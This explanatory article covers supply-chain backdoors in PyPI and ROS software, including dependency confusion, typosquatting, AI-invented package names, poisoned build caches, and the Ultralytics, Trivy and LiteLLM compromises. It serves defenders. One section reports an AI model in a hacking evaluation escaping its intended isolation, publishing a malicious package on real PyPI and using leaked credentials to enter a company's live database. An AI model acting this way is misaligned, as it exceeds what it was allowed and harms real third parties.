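# Supply-chain backdoors in open-source robotics and machine-learning software, and how they are detected

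## How open-source code reaches a robot or a training machine

A software supply chain consists of the people, services and files through which a program reaches the machine that runs it. Most of that chain is open source for robots and machine-learning systems. A team that trains an image-recognition model or programs a robot arm writes a small part of the code itself and downloads the rest as packages, which are named, versioned bundles of software that an installer can set up. Packages come from public download services called registries. The registry for Python, the main language of machine learning, is the Python Package Index (PyPI). The registry for the Robot Operating System (ROS), the open-source libraries and tools on which many robots run, is packages.ros.org.

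A supply-chain backdoor is malicious code that someone placed in software which users obtain through a channel they trust. Here the term includes code that gives an attacker lasting secret access, as "backdoor" implies, but also programs that steal passwords once and stop, and programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's hardware.

A backdoor is deliberate, whereas an ordinary vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker still has to find and exploit. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (Ryan, Ifti and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious package as one built to do harm. The usual remedy for a vulnerability is to install the fixed version quickly, but a new backdoor also arrives in the newest version. The tutorial site Real Python, in *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* (October 2026), therefore recommends both auditing for known vulnerabilities and waiting before installing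 new releases. A model trained to misbehave on a secret trigger is a separate subject, because the harm lies in its learned weights and not in program code.

### One install from PyPI

The company Ultralytics publishes a toolkit of the same name for finding and outlining objects in images. Users install it with one command, `pip install ultralytics`, which runs Python's standard installer, pip. According to Ultralytics, the command installs the package, a command-line tool and dependencies (other packages it needs) such as OpenCV and NumPy, along with a default build of the PyTorch machine-learning library if the machine has none.

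pip begins with the name. It looks up the word "ultralytics" on PyPI, and those eleven letters are all that identifies the project. The user is trusting their own spelling, the person who registered the name, and PyPI to return the right project. Some companies also run a private registry for their own packages and have pip search both. In that case pip gives neither location priority and takes the best version number it finds in either. The Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), the group that maintains pip, warns in *pip install* that an attacker can exploit this by publishing a package on the public registry under the private package's name.

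Unless the user asks for a particular version, pip installs the newest stable release that is compatible. *ultralytics 8.4.113* by Jocher and Qiu (2026) lists 30 releases for July 2026, three of them on 29 July, so two machines set up a day apart will often run different code. The user is trusting whoever was able to publish most recently, and hardly anyone has had time to inspect the release. pip normally doesn't upgrade a package that is already installed, so the risk is mainly to new machines and to automated jobs that start from an empty environment each time.

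Publishing is largely automatic. In many projects a build pipeline, a set of automated jobs that often run on GitHub Actions, tests the code, builds the release and uploads it. A publishing token traditionally authorizes uploads to PyPI. This is a secret string that lets anyone who holds it upload new versions of a package, and PyPI cannot distinguish the maintainer from a thief who has the token. Trusted Publishing, a newer arrangement, replaces the stored secret with a short-lived permission. Pipelines also tend to hold many credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, list those for package registries, model registries and production clusters, and note that a compromised pipeline can add malicious code to a release that still carries valid signatures.

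pip then works out the dependencies. Ultralytics directly requires 13 packages, going by a 2025 copy of its project file on the code-hosting site DagsHub: among them are torch, numpy, opencv-python, requests and pillow. Most of the requirements set only a minimum version, such as numpy 1.23.0 or later, so the newest-release rule applies again to each. Those packages have dependencies of their own, which are transitive dependencies from the user's point of view. The small download library requests, for instance, needs four more. On a Linux machine with an NVIDIA graphics card the complete list typically runs to several dozen packages. The exact number varies with the machine and the day, and a user can get it without installing anything, through pip's dry-run option and its report of what it would install.

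Ultralytics is not an extreme case. *PyPitfall* (2025) covers 378,573 packages on PyPI and gives an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 transitive dependencies per package. The second figure overstates the number of distinct dependencies because it counts a package each time it recurs in the tree. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a reference stack for a whole AI system. Its 48 open-source projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and resolve to 11,508 transitive packages, with roughly 392 million lines of code.

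The number of people who maintain the packages in an install may be a better measure of how much trust it requires than the number of packages. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) measures, among other things, the number of distinct PyPI maintainer accounts behind an install, because an attacker who takes over any one of them could insert code downstream. A user who installs a single package by name relies on all of these accounts and has probably heard of very few of them.

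Once the list of packages is settled, pip downloads a file for each one and checks its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file, even of one character, gives a different hash. PyPI supplies a hash with each download link, and pip compares it with the hash of the file that arrives. This catches damaged downloads but does little against an attacker, because the hash comes from the same place as the file, and someone who can replace the file there can also replace the hash. PyPA states in *Secure installs* that pip makes no checks against remote tampering by default.

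pip also has a stricter mode, in which the user keeps a local list of exact versions and their hashes, and pip refuses any file that does not match, including transitive dependencies. According to the copy of pip's documentation in Debian's *repeatable-installs.md*, this protects the user even if an attacker has compromised PyPI itself. Many installs don't use this mode. For example, an October 2025 log from piwheels, a service that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, contains the line "Given no hashes to check" for an NVIDIA library. Even in the stricter mode, a matching hash shows only that the file is the one somebody recorded earlier, so a file that was already malicious when its hash was recorded will pass the check.

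Whether pip runs a package's code during installation depends on the file's format. A wheel is ready to install, so pip copies its contents into place without running any of them. A source distribution contains source code from which pip must first build a wheel. The build runs code that the package's author wrote, with the user's full permissions, and can also bring in further packages. In the piwheels log, the NVIDIA download was a 630-byte source distribution, and pip went straight on to install the packages needed to build it. Attackers have used this build step heavily. Ryan and colleagues examined 370 malicious Python packages by hand and found 86% of the suspicious code features in `setup.py`, a file that runs during an install from source. A user can tell pip to accept only wheels, which prevents packages from running their code during installation.

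When a program first imports Ultralytics, Python runs the opening code of that package and of everything it imports. Certain startup files run even without an import. By this point, every author on the dependency list can run code on the user's machine. Ultralytics also downloads its trained models automatically on first use, from the project's own release page. pip does not handle this download, so a local list of hashes does not cover it. Some model files, notably those in Python's pickle format, can run code when a program loads them.

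### One ROS 2 package

Code for ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, takes a longer route that involves more people. A maintainer first puts source code in a public repository under an open-source licence. The maintainer then follows the steps in ROS's *Index Your Packages* to request that the repository be added to rosdistro, the public list of what belongs to each ROS distribution, and a reviewer looks at the request. An example request from the robotics training company The Construct, which gives an idea of what the reviewer checks, has three boxes to confirm that the package declares a licence, the repository contains a licence file, and the maintainer expects the package to build. A reviewer could confirm all three without looking for malicious code, so at this stage the robot's operator is still trusting the maintainer.

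To release a version, the maintainer raises the version number, tags the source, and runs a tool called bloom. The tool copies the tagged source to a separate release repository and opens a second request to rosdistro, which a reviewer usually merges within a day or two. This requires a GitHub access token. ROS's *First Time Release* recommends a token that has no expiry date, can write to the maintainer's public repositories, and is stored in a plain file in their home directory. A thief who copied that file could change the source or the release repository, but a reviewer would still have to approve any new version before it could be published this way.

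After the merge, the ROS build farm processes the new release. The farm is a group of servers that Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, provides and maintains. Its jobs check rosdistro for new version numbers, every 15 minutes in the example from ROS's *release jobs*. One job fetches the source from the release repository, and another builds the installable package inside a container that holds only the declared dependencies and the packaging tools.

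Projects upload finished files to PyPI, which doesn't require them to match the public source. ROS maintainers instead submit source code, and the ROS build farm builds the package from it. This keeps the maintainer's computer out of the build, but it sends every official package through one set of machines, which intruders compromised in 2019.

The farm then automatically moves new packages into a testing repository, and every two to four weeks a release manager manually moves that repository's contents into the main one. This testing stage, which PyPI lacks, also gives people a chance to notice something wrong before most robots receive the packages.

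The robot installs packages from the main repository with apt, Ubuntu Linux's package manager, which checks a digital signature. To sign something, the holder of a private key computes a string from its contents. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the string came from that private key and that nobody has altered the contents since. ROS signs the index of its repository, which is linked by hashes to every package in it, so one signature covers them all. The signature matters more than usual here because packages.ros.org did not offer encrypted connections in 2025, according to a maintainer in the discussion under the ROS Infrastructure PMC's *ROS signing key migration guide*. Without the signature, anyone on the network path could replace a package.

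Under the current steps in ROS's *Installing on Ubuntu*, the user gets the public key by downloading a small package from GitHub and installing it directly. The package also contains the repository's address. Later keys arrive as updates through the ROS repositories. The operator is therefore trusting GitHub for the first key, and after that whoever controls the repository and its private key. The signature is evidence only of a package's origin, so if the build farm builds malicious source, the repository signs the result like any other package. apt also installs with administrator rights, so a malicious ROS package starts with more power over the machine than a Python package in an ordinary user's account.

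### Robots that use both routes, and what attackers want from them

Many robots use software installed through both apt and pip. A vision node, for example, is a ROS program that finds objects in camera images and passes their positions to the rest of the robot. Its ROS libraries come through apt with a signature. If it uses Ultralytics to find the objects, that package comes through pip, usually with no check against tampering. Ultralytics and the ROS libraries then run in the same process.

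Some robot software is installed entirely from PyPI. LeRobot, a robot-learning toolkit, has optional packages for connecting to real robots, which Hugging Face's *Installation* lists under "hardware". The package-data site DepScope counted 138 declared requirements for LeRobot in April 2026, but that total includes optional packages and some repeats, so a typical install is smaller. The list includes PyPI libraries that read depth cameras and drive the servo motors in a robot's joints.

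Attackers have several reasons to target such machines, the most immediate of which is probably to steal credentials. Training machines commonly hold keys to cloud accounts and to model providers' paid services, which an attacker can use or sell elsewhere. LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to many model providers, tends to run on machines that store these keys. Cesarano and Monperrus report that a backdoored LiteLLM release in early 2026 stole cloud credentials, server login keys and the secrets of computing clusters.

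Computing power also attracts attackers, since the graphics processors that train models can mine cryptocurrency. Ryan and colleagues counted 114 instances of data theft in their sample and only 2 of a connection to a mining pool, which suggests that theft is a much more common aim. But they sampled malicious Python packages of every kind, and mining earns more on a training machine than on an ordinary laptop.

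On a robot, a malicious package can also cause physical movement. It has the same access as the rest of the software, and in a default ROS 2 set-up any program on the robot's network can send motion commands.

An attacker can enter either route at six points:

- the name, by registering a package that users will install by mistake;
- a source change, by getting malicious code into the project's own repository;
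- the build, by altering the pipeline or build farm so that the release differs from its source;
- the publishing credential, by stealing a token and uploading a release directly;
- the signing key, by using a repository's private key to make packages that apt will accept;
- the model file, by hiding code in a download that runs when a program loads it.

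## Malicious packages that get installed because of their name

Anyone with a PyPI account can upload a package under a name that is unused on PyPI. An attacker who picks the right name can therefore get code onto other people's machines without stealing a token or altering an existing project. The name may match that of a private package, resemble that of a popular one, or be one that AI coding assistants tend to make up.

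### Dependency confusion and the torchtriton case

PyTorch publishes its stable releases on PyPI and its daily test versions, called nightly builds, in its own registry. In late 2022 the nightly build for Linux required torchtriton, a package that compiles code for graphics cards. PyTorch kept torchtriton only in its own registry and had not claimed the name on PyPI, so someone outside the project was able to register it there and upload a malicious package. According to PyTorch's notice of the incident, people who installed the nightly build on Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December 2022 received the malicious package instead of the real one. The attack did not affect the stable releases.

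Security researchers call this use of a private package's name "dependency confusion". Users of the nightly build had installed it with the option `--extra-index-url`, which made pip search PyTorch's registry as well as PyPI ("index" is pip's word for a registry). pip read the nightly build's list of dependencies and searched both registries for torchtriton. It found a project with that name in each, but had no information showing that the two belonged to different people.

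It is not entirely clear why pip preferred the copy on PyPI. PyTorch says PyPI takes precedence over other registries, but this conflicts with the best-version rule in PyPA's current documentation. The version numbers partly fit that rule. Safety CLI's *Torchtriton*, an entry in a package-security database, lists versions 2.0.0 and 3.0.0 of the malicious package, with 3.0.0 dated 30 December. According to Anaconda's *torchtriton* listing, PyTorch's own builds for conda, another installer, start at 2.0.0 followed by a build label.

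Version 3.0.0 would rank above those builds, but a plain 2.0.0 should not, because pip ranks a version with a build label above the same version without one. The version rule could therefore explain the installs on the last day but not the earlier ones, unless the pip builds were numbered differently from the conda builds. This explanation also depends on which versions of torchtriton the nightly build would accept.

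The malicious package contained a program that ran when other code imported the triton module. PyTorch doesn't import triton by default, so installing the package was not enough to run the program. The program collected the computer's name, the username and the environment variables, where many people keep access keys. It also read the system's list of user accounts, the user's Git settings, the folder that holds SSH login keys, and the first 1,000 files in the home directory, skipping any of about 100 kilobytes or more. It then sent all of this to an outside server.

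Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* reports over 3,000 downloads, against about 1.5 million for the main PyTorch package in the same period. TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* reports over 2,000. Some users never imported triton, and security companies routinely download new packages to inspect them, so neither figure is a count of victims.

The person who uploaded the package claimed to be a security researcher. Its PyPI page stated that this was not the real torchtriton, but pip doesn't display these pages during an install, so few of the people affected would have seen it. In a statement that TechRadar reprinted, the uploader apologised for collecting too much, claimed to have deleted the data, and mentioned a 29 December report to Facebook, where PyTorch began. Other experts doubted this account because the program took login keys and was built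 to resist analysis. Wiz noted that nobody had verified the claim and advised users to revoke any secrets stored on an affected machine. This was sound advice whatever the uploader intended, because the keys had already left the machine.

PyTorch's developers learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December. They withdrew the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton, and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI. They also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and give them the torchtriton name. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* describes placeholders as the common defence, and one that NVIDIA uses for its own libraries.

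A later forum thread, *How long are nightly whls available*, shows the new arrangement at work. A user tried to install an old nightly build directly from its file address. The build required one exact version of pytorch-triton, including its build label, but pip could find only the placeholder, version 0.0.1, and stopped with an error. An error of this kind would have prevented the theft in December 2022.

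### How pip and newer installers choose between registries

pip still merges the contents of every registry it searches. Stufft (2023), in *PEP 708*, a formal proposal to change Python's packaging rules, traced dependency confusion to this habit. The name "torchtriton" means one thing on PyPI and possibly another in PyTorch's registry, and pip treats them as the same. But always keeping registries apart would break legitimate uses. piwheels, for instance, exists to supply Raspberry Pi builds of packages whose main home is PyPI.

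Stufft proposed that registries publish the relationship between projects that share a name. A registry's operator could declare that a project there extends one on PyPI. Alternatively, a project's owner could list every registry that hosts the project, but the list would count only if all of those registries published the same list. An attacker who registered a private name on PyPI could not meet that condition, because the private registry would not list PyPI. If a name appeared in two registries and neither declaration covered it, the installer would stop.

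The Python community accepted the proposal provisionally, on condition that PyPI, one other registry and pip all implemented it. Three years later they had not all done so, and in 2026 the proposal was formally rejected. Even with a full implementation, an attacker could have made installs of a private project fail by registering its name on PyPI. Stufft therefore advised owners to register their projects' names early, but warned that some registries forbid reserving names for defence.

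uv, a newer installer from the company Astral, avoids the problem by searching registries in order. According to Astral's *Package indexes*, uv stops at the first registry that has the name and considers only the versions there. PyPI comes last by default. With PyTorch's registry listed as an extra one, uv would have taken torchtriton from PyTorch and never looked at the copy on PyPI. A user can switch to something close to pip's behaviour, but Astral named that setting `unsafe-best-match`.

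*PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024), a draft that compares the two approaches, calls pip's "version priority" and uv's "index priority". Because uv searches registries in order, a private registry that has fallen behind PyPI will keep supplying old versions, including ones with known vulnerabilities. If a name is missing from the private registry, perhaps because someone deleted the package or misspelt its name, uv goes on to search PyPI and may find an attacker's package there. A user can prevent this by tying the package to one named registry in the project's configuration.

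pip users can get similar protection by giving pip a single registry. The option `--index-url` replaces PyPI, whereas `--extra-index-url` adds to it. This works only if the chosen registry holds every dependency, so companies often run one that also passes on approved packages from PyPI. That registry then has to keep private and public names apart itself.

A lock file, the list of exact versions and hashes that pip's stricter mode uses, also prevents the confusion, even when pip searches several registries. pip discards any file whose hash is not on the list before it compares versions, so it would never have considered a malicious 3.0.0. PyPI (2026) recommends lock files to application developers. However, a lock file created during those days in December could still have listed the malicious file.

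### Typosquatting and impersonation

Typosquatting needs only one registry. The attacker registers a name close to that of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype the popular name. An example from 2026 is anthropy, which imitated anthropic, the Python library for using Anthropic's AI models. According to *Malicious code in anthropy (PyPI)*, an entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, importing the package or running its anthropy command gave an outside machine a command line on the victim's computer.

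The package was crude and contained nothing else. A developer who mistyped the name only while installing, but correctly wrote `import anthropic` in their code, would probably have got an error message and no infection. The torchtriton package was more dangerous in this respect, because it put its program inside the triton module, where code written for the real package would run it.

Some malicious packages impersonate a real project without misspelling its name. The package sympy-dev combined the name of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, with an ending that suggests a development version. In the Python forum thread *Find out more information about a typosquatted package*, a SymPy maintainer said the project had never published anything under that name. The maintainer had learned of the package from news articles after it was removed, and asked who had removed it and whether PyPI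 had blocked the name. Other attackers use the name of an organisation, as with the fake Alibaba AI Labs packages on PyPI.

Python users can easily guess a package's name wrong, because a project's name on PyPI need not match the name that programs import or the command that users type. OpenCV, for example, is installed as `opencv-python` but imported as `cv2`. Someone who knows a tool only by its command may assume the package has the same name, and an attacker can register that name if it is free.

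Registries have to provide some of the defence. *Principles for Package Repository Security*, guidance from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, calls for every registry to take steps against typosquatting, even at the most basic level of maturity. It suggests detecting similar names or using namespaces, which put all of an organisation's packages under a prefix that only the organisation can use. Detecting similar names works best against misspellings. A namespace would also help against a package like sympy-dev, provided users know the real prefix.

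Hashes offer little protection against these packages. A lock file stops a developer from mistyping a name on later installs, but if the wrong name goes into the project's list of requirements, the lock file will record the malicious package's hash and the package will pass the hash check. A reviewer can catch the mistake when someone adds a new name to that list, by checking the package's age on PyPI and comparing its name with the installation instructions in the real project's repository.

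### Package names that AI coding assistants invent

AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who can predict such a name can register it and wait for developers to follow the recommendation. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* credits to Seth Larson, who works on Python security. It can work even if the developer spells everything correctly, since the mistake is in the assistant's output. An assistant that can run commands may install the package before anyone has read its name.

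The attack is practical only if assistants invent the same names repeatedly. Kaspersky's *How AI creates “slopsquatting” supply-chain risks* describes an experiment in which researchers took 500 prompts that had already led to an invented package name and ran each ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came up again in every run. Because the researchers chose prompts known to cause the problem, this figure doesn't measure how often assistants invent names in ordinary use. But the repetition means an attacker could collect promising names by asking an assistant typical programming questions.

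A registry check designed to catch misspellings of real package names would probably miss most of the invented names in the same experiment, because only 13% were one character away from a real name. Another 9% were real names from a different programming language, and 38% were plausible but differed more from any real package name.

More recent results suggest that the same invented names also recur across models. *5 AI Coding Tools Invented the Same 127 Fake Packages* (2026), an article on Secure.com, describes a July 2026 paper that found 127 names invented by all five models tested. An attacker who registered one of these names would not need to know which of the five a victim uses. As of April, 53 of the names were still free to register. The other 74 were unavailable, which alone is weak evidence of attacks because defenders and ordinary developers register names too.

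It can be hard to tell malicious registrations from harmless ones, as PyPI's administrators found in 2025. On 8 July a user told them that an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, had recommended a project that did not exist, which led them to a much larger set of registrations. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) reports that someone had created more than 250 accounts and used them to publish 1,525 projects with no code in them between 26 June and 11 July, 740 of them on a single day. The administrators suspected a rehearsal for an attack, removed the projects, and blocked new registrations from the email domain inbox.ru.

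The initial explanation of the motive was wrong. PyPI's *inbox.ru Domain Prohibition Follow-up* (2025) reports that the accounts belonged to the security team of the company that owns the domain. The team had been reserving names so that nobody could use them to attack the company's own systems, and no malicious code was involved. The company apologised and agreed to stop, and PyPI lifted the block. The case is evidence that AI models direct users to projects that don't exist, and that a company's security team thought the danger serious enough to register names in bulk.

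Volunteers have tried the same defence on a smaller scale. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, another Python forum thread, one volunteer describes registering likely names that begin with "mcp-", a common prefix for packages that connect AI models to other tools. A reply suggests asking PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names instead. This seems better where a name has no legitimate use, because nobody has to maintain a placeholder or protect the account that owns it from attackers. Neither approach can cover every name a model might invent, so PyPI also asks users to verify any name an AI model suggests.

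### A malicious package that an AI model published

In 2026 an AI model published malicious code on PyPI under an unclaimed name. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the incident on 30 July. Anthropic had been testing its model Claude Mythos 5 in an exercise that required breaking into a fictional company's systems. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

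In the exercise, the model found instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model registered the name and uploaded a malicious package, expecting the target to install it. The name came from the exercise's documents and not from a coding assistant that had invented it, but the weakness was the same. A real company's setup guide could easily have this weakness, for instance if it mentioned an internal package without explaining where to get it.

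PyPI's registration checks slowed the attack considerably but did not stop it. According to Anthropic's later and fuller assessment, the model settled on the plan within its first 70 actions but did not publish the package until around action 1,400. It spent most of the time between looking for an email address that PyPI would accept for registration, and finally found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

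PyPI's automated security removed the package within about an hour, but it had already run on 15 outside systems. According to the July account, one of the 15 was a security company's scanner. In the later assessment, Anthropic said it believed all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. If so, the name deceived no developers, and the episode is mainly a lesson for people who run scanners. One scanner exposed its own access credentials while installing the package, and the model used them to enter that company's live database, so a machine that installs unknown packages shouldn't hold credentials for anything else.

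Anthropic also revised its explanation of the model's behaviour. In July it had attributed the upload to the model's mistaken belief that the internet was part of the simulation. It later found that the model had disregarded considerable evidence against this belief, and called its conduct reckless.

### How ROS turns a dependency name into a package

ROS packages normally list their dependencies under standard names called keys, rather than as apt or pip package names. A tool called rosdep translates each key into a package name for the machine's operating system, using tables in rosdistro, the same public repository that lists the contents of each ROS distribution. On Ubuntu, the key `python3-numpy` maps to the apt package of that name. If the dependency is itself a ROS package, rosdep adds a prefix for the distribution, so `sensor_msgs` becomes `ros-jazzy-sensor-msgs` on the Jazzy release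 of ROS 2. Some keys, which usually end in `-pip`, map to a project on PyPI.

rosdep's tables give some protection against bad names. If a key isn't in them, rosdep reports an error and doesn't search PyPI for a similar name. A misspelt or invented key will therefore usually fail unless someone has added it to the tables, and new entries in the public tables go through review.

For keys that lead to PyPI, the protection covers only the name. The table specifies which project to install, and pip chooses the release as usual. If the project's owner deleted it, the table could still point to a name that anyone might register. Attackers have exploited abandoned names in npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Wiz mentions two npm packages, once used by Amazon Web Services, that attackers replaced with malicious versions after they were removed. OpenSSF's more advanced recommendations would prevent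 anyone from reusing a deleted package's name and version number together, but may still allow a new version under the old name.

A company can also give rosdep extra tables for its own software. If one of these tables maps a key to a private Python package, and pip searches both the company's registry and PyPI, the robot is exposed in the same way as the users of PyTorch's nightly build. To prevent this, the company can likewise register the name on PyPI or restrict pip to its own registry. For the public tables, a robot's operator can list the keys that map to PyPI projects and check that each project still exists and has the expected owner.

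## Poisoned build pipelines and stolen publishing tokens

Malicious packages with lookalike or invented names depend on somebody getting a name wrong. An attacker who can publish a new version of a genuine package doesn't need anyone to make that mistake, because pip installs the newest version by default. To publish a new version, the attacker needs either the project's publishing token or control of the pipeline that builds and uploads its releases.

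The publishing token is often stored in the build pipeline, so an attacker who gets into the pipeline also gets the token. Nesbitt (2026), in *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*, counted about 56,000 repositories that use the standard GitHub Actions step for uploading to PyPI. About 44,000 of them still relied on a stored token instead of Trusted Publishing. A stored token usually stays valid until someone revokes it.

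### Ultralytics and the poisoned cache

In December 2024 an attacker got a cryptocurrency miner into four releases of Ultralytics, the image-recognition toolkit. The attack began with a pull request, a proposed change that any GitHub user can send to a public project. GitHub Actions can start a job automatically when a pull request arrives. Since the change may come from a stranger, the ordinary trigger gives the job few permissions and none of the project's secrets. Ultralytics instead used `pull_request_target` for a job that formatted incoming code. This trigger runs the job as part of the main project, with access to its secrets.

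The formatting job also inserted the name of the contributor's branch (the line of development that holds the proposed change) into a shell command. GitHub pastes text like this into the command before the shell reads it, as Woodruff explained in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (2025). The shell therefore processes the project's command and the stranger's text as one command, and putting quotation marks around the text doesn't prevent this. On 4 December the attacker opened two pull requests from branches whose names contained a command to download and run a script, and the job ran that command.

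Ultralytics had already fixed this flaw once, on 14 August 2024, the same day a researcher reported it, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Ten days later, a new version of the same component reintroduced it.

According to Woodruff, the script stole four credentials: the job's own GitHub token, an access token for the project's bot account, a token for the build cache, and a PyPI token that the project had stopped using but never revoked.

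The attacker used the cache token first. A build cache keeps files that one job has downloaded so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. Jobs in the same repository shared the cache, and GitHub did not securely separate the entries of different branches. An attacker could therefore use a minor job, such as one that only checks formatting, to leave an altered file for the publishing job to pick up. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) had described this technique, called cache poisoning, seven months earlier. GitGuardian recovered the attacker's deleted script and found that it was a copy of Khan's published demonstration.

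The cache token also worked for six hours, even after the job that held it had ended. GitHub has since stopped finished jobs from writing to the cache, but Khan noted in January 2025 that an attacker can still poison the cache while a job is running.

The Ultralytics publishing job restored Python packages from the cache before building a release. Any push to the repository started the job, but a check restricted it to one maintainer's account. Woodruff reports that the attacker disabled this check and presumably used the stolen bot account to push the change that started the job. The job built version 8.3.41 with the miner inside and uploaded it to PyPI at 20:51 UTC, less than an hour after the second pull request. The toolkit's source code on GitHub was clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the miner.

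Version 8.3.41 stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42 followed on 5 December and lasted an hour. According to Snyk's timeline, the account of Glenn Jocher, one of the toolkit's authors, started the second release. It may have been intended as a clean replacement but built from the same poisoned cache.

The maintainers then fixed the formatting job but left the old PyPI token active. On 7 December the attacker used that token to upload versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 without going through the pipeline. Each was available for about eight hours.

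### How investigators distinguished the two methods

Ultralytics had adopted Trusted Publishing, and its pipeline attached a provenance attestation to each release. The attestation is a signed statement of which repository and pipeline produced a file, and a public log records the signature.

Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid attestations, so PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* concluded that both files had come through the project's real pipeline. The malicious code must therefore have been in the repository or have entered during the build, and investigators traced it to the cache. In a comment that Socket reproduced, Woodruff added that the attestations supplied a signed time and the exact source version, which helped confirm the cache-poisoning theory.

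Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and no corresponding activity in the repository, which indicated that they had been uploaded directly with a token. Nesbitt writes that a stored token was also used to upload the first two versions, but that is hard to reconcile with the attestations those versions had.

The attestations helped investigators but protected no users at the time, because installers did not check them. An installer that required an attestation for every Ultralytics release could have rejected the versions of 7 December. It would still have accepted those of 4 and 5 December, because their attestations correctly named the pipeline that the attacker had poisoned.

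PyPI also saw a way to identify forgotten tokens. If a project keeps releasing through Trusted Publishing while an old token goes unused, the project probably no longer needs the token and can revoke it.

Woodruff thought users were very lucky that the attacker chose something as noisy and relatively harmless as a miner. Attackers in 2026 mostly stole credentials, which does more damage and is harder to notice.

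### Trivy and movable version tags

Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their pipelines, where it can often read the pipeline's credentials. In March 2026, attackers added code to Trivy that stole those credentials.

The attack began with the same trigger as the one at Ultralytics, `pull_request_target`. Trend Micro reports that in late February someone exploited a Trivy job that used it and stole an access token for the project's bot account. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but it did not replace them all at once and thinks the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

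On 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of the scanner, Trivy 0.69.4. They also altered existing versions of two Trivy actions, which are ready-made pipeline steps that other projects can use from their repositories.

A project that uses an action normally specifies it by name and version tag. In Git, the version-control system GitHub uses, a tag is a label attached to one snapshot of the code, called a commit. Whoever controls the repository can move the label to a different commit. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags of Trivy's main action to malicious commits. Any pipeline that used one of those tags ran the attackers' code the next time it started, even though its own repository had not changed.

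Nesbitt compares using a third-party action to running `pip install` without the protection of a lock file. GitHub Actions kept no record of which commit a tag had previously pointed to.

To disguise the change, the attackers copied the author, date and message of each original commit. They also let the real scan run after their own code, so users saw the results they expected. Someone who examined the commits closely could have spotted the forgery, because the replacements lacked the GitHub signature that the originals had carried. Some of the replacements also claimed to date from 2021 or 2022 but built on a commit from March 2026.

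The remedy is to specify an action by the full hash of its commit, which nobody can move to other code. This protection is not quite complete, because the action may itself use another action by tag. It is also uncommon. In a May 2026 scan, Nesbitt found actions without a fixed hash in about 86,000 repositories linked to PyPI packages, or 91% of those that used any third-party action. A month after the March attack, 403 PyPI packages still used Trivy's action by tag. GitHub has announced a lock file for actions but has not committed to a date.

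GitHub also offers immutable releases, which are supposed to prevent later changes. Aqua Security contradicts itself on whether this feature helped. In one passage, it credits the feature with saving the single tag that escaped. In another, it says the attackers skipped this tag because it already pointed to the code they were building on, and warns that GitHub labelled the malicious versions "Immutable" too. It is therefore safer for a project to use the commit hash.

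Trivy 0.69.4 was available for about three hours, and some of the moved tags stayed malicious for about twelve. Aqua Security had still not shut out the attackers, who published two more malicious versions on 22 March as Docker images (bundles of a program and everything it needs to run).

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the library that passes requests to many AI model providers, used Trivy to scan its code. LiteLLM's two leading executives blame Trivy for the theft of the project's publishing credentials. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes three weaknesses in the project's CircleCI pipeline: all steps shared one environment, that environment held long-lived publishing credentials, and the pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version. A malicious scanner could therefore have read the PyPI publishing credentials, which a scanner does not need.

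The exact route of the theft remains unproven. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined logs of LiteLLM's security-test job between 19 and 24 March and found that every sampled run had installed the clean Trivy 0.69.3. LiteLLM did not use Trivy's GitHub action either, so the moved tags could not have affected it. Boost Security thinks the most likely explanation is that another job or a developer's machine ran the malicious version from GitHub or a Docker image. PyPI also attributes the theft to Trivy. The timing fits, but nobody has published a log of the malicious scanner running at LiteLLM.

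The security-test job alone had access to more than 230 secrets. Judging by their names, these included PyPI logins, GitHub tokens, database addresses and keys for many cloud and AI services. If the malicious scanner ran in that job, LiteLLM lost control of these secrets as well as its releases.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon after. They bypassed the pipeline, and GitHub had no matching release for either version. Both contained a program that collected cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and environment variables, encrypted them and sent them to an outside server. In 1.82.7 the program ran only when other code loaded LiteLLM's proxy module. The attackers added a startup file to 1.82.8 so that the program ran whenever Python started.

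The attackers also controlled the GitHub account of Krrish Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive. They used it to make 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes and to deface 182 of Dholakia's personal ones. Boost Security says the exposed repositories included production set-ups for several large customers, and one repository contained a private key. These customers' credentials were therefore at risk even if the customers had never installed the malicious versions.

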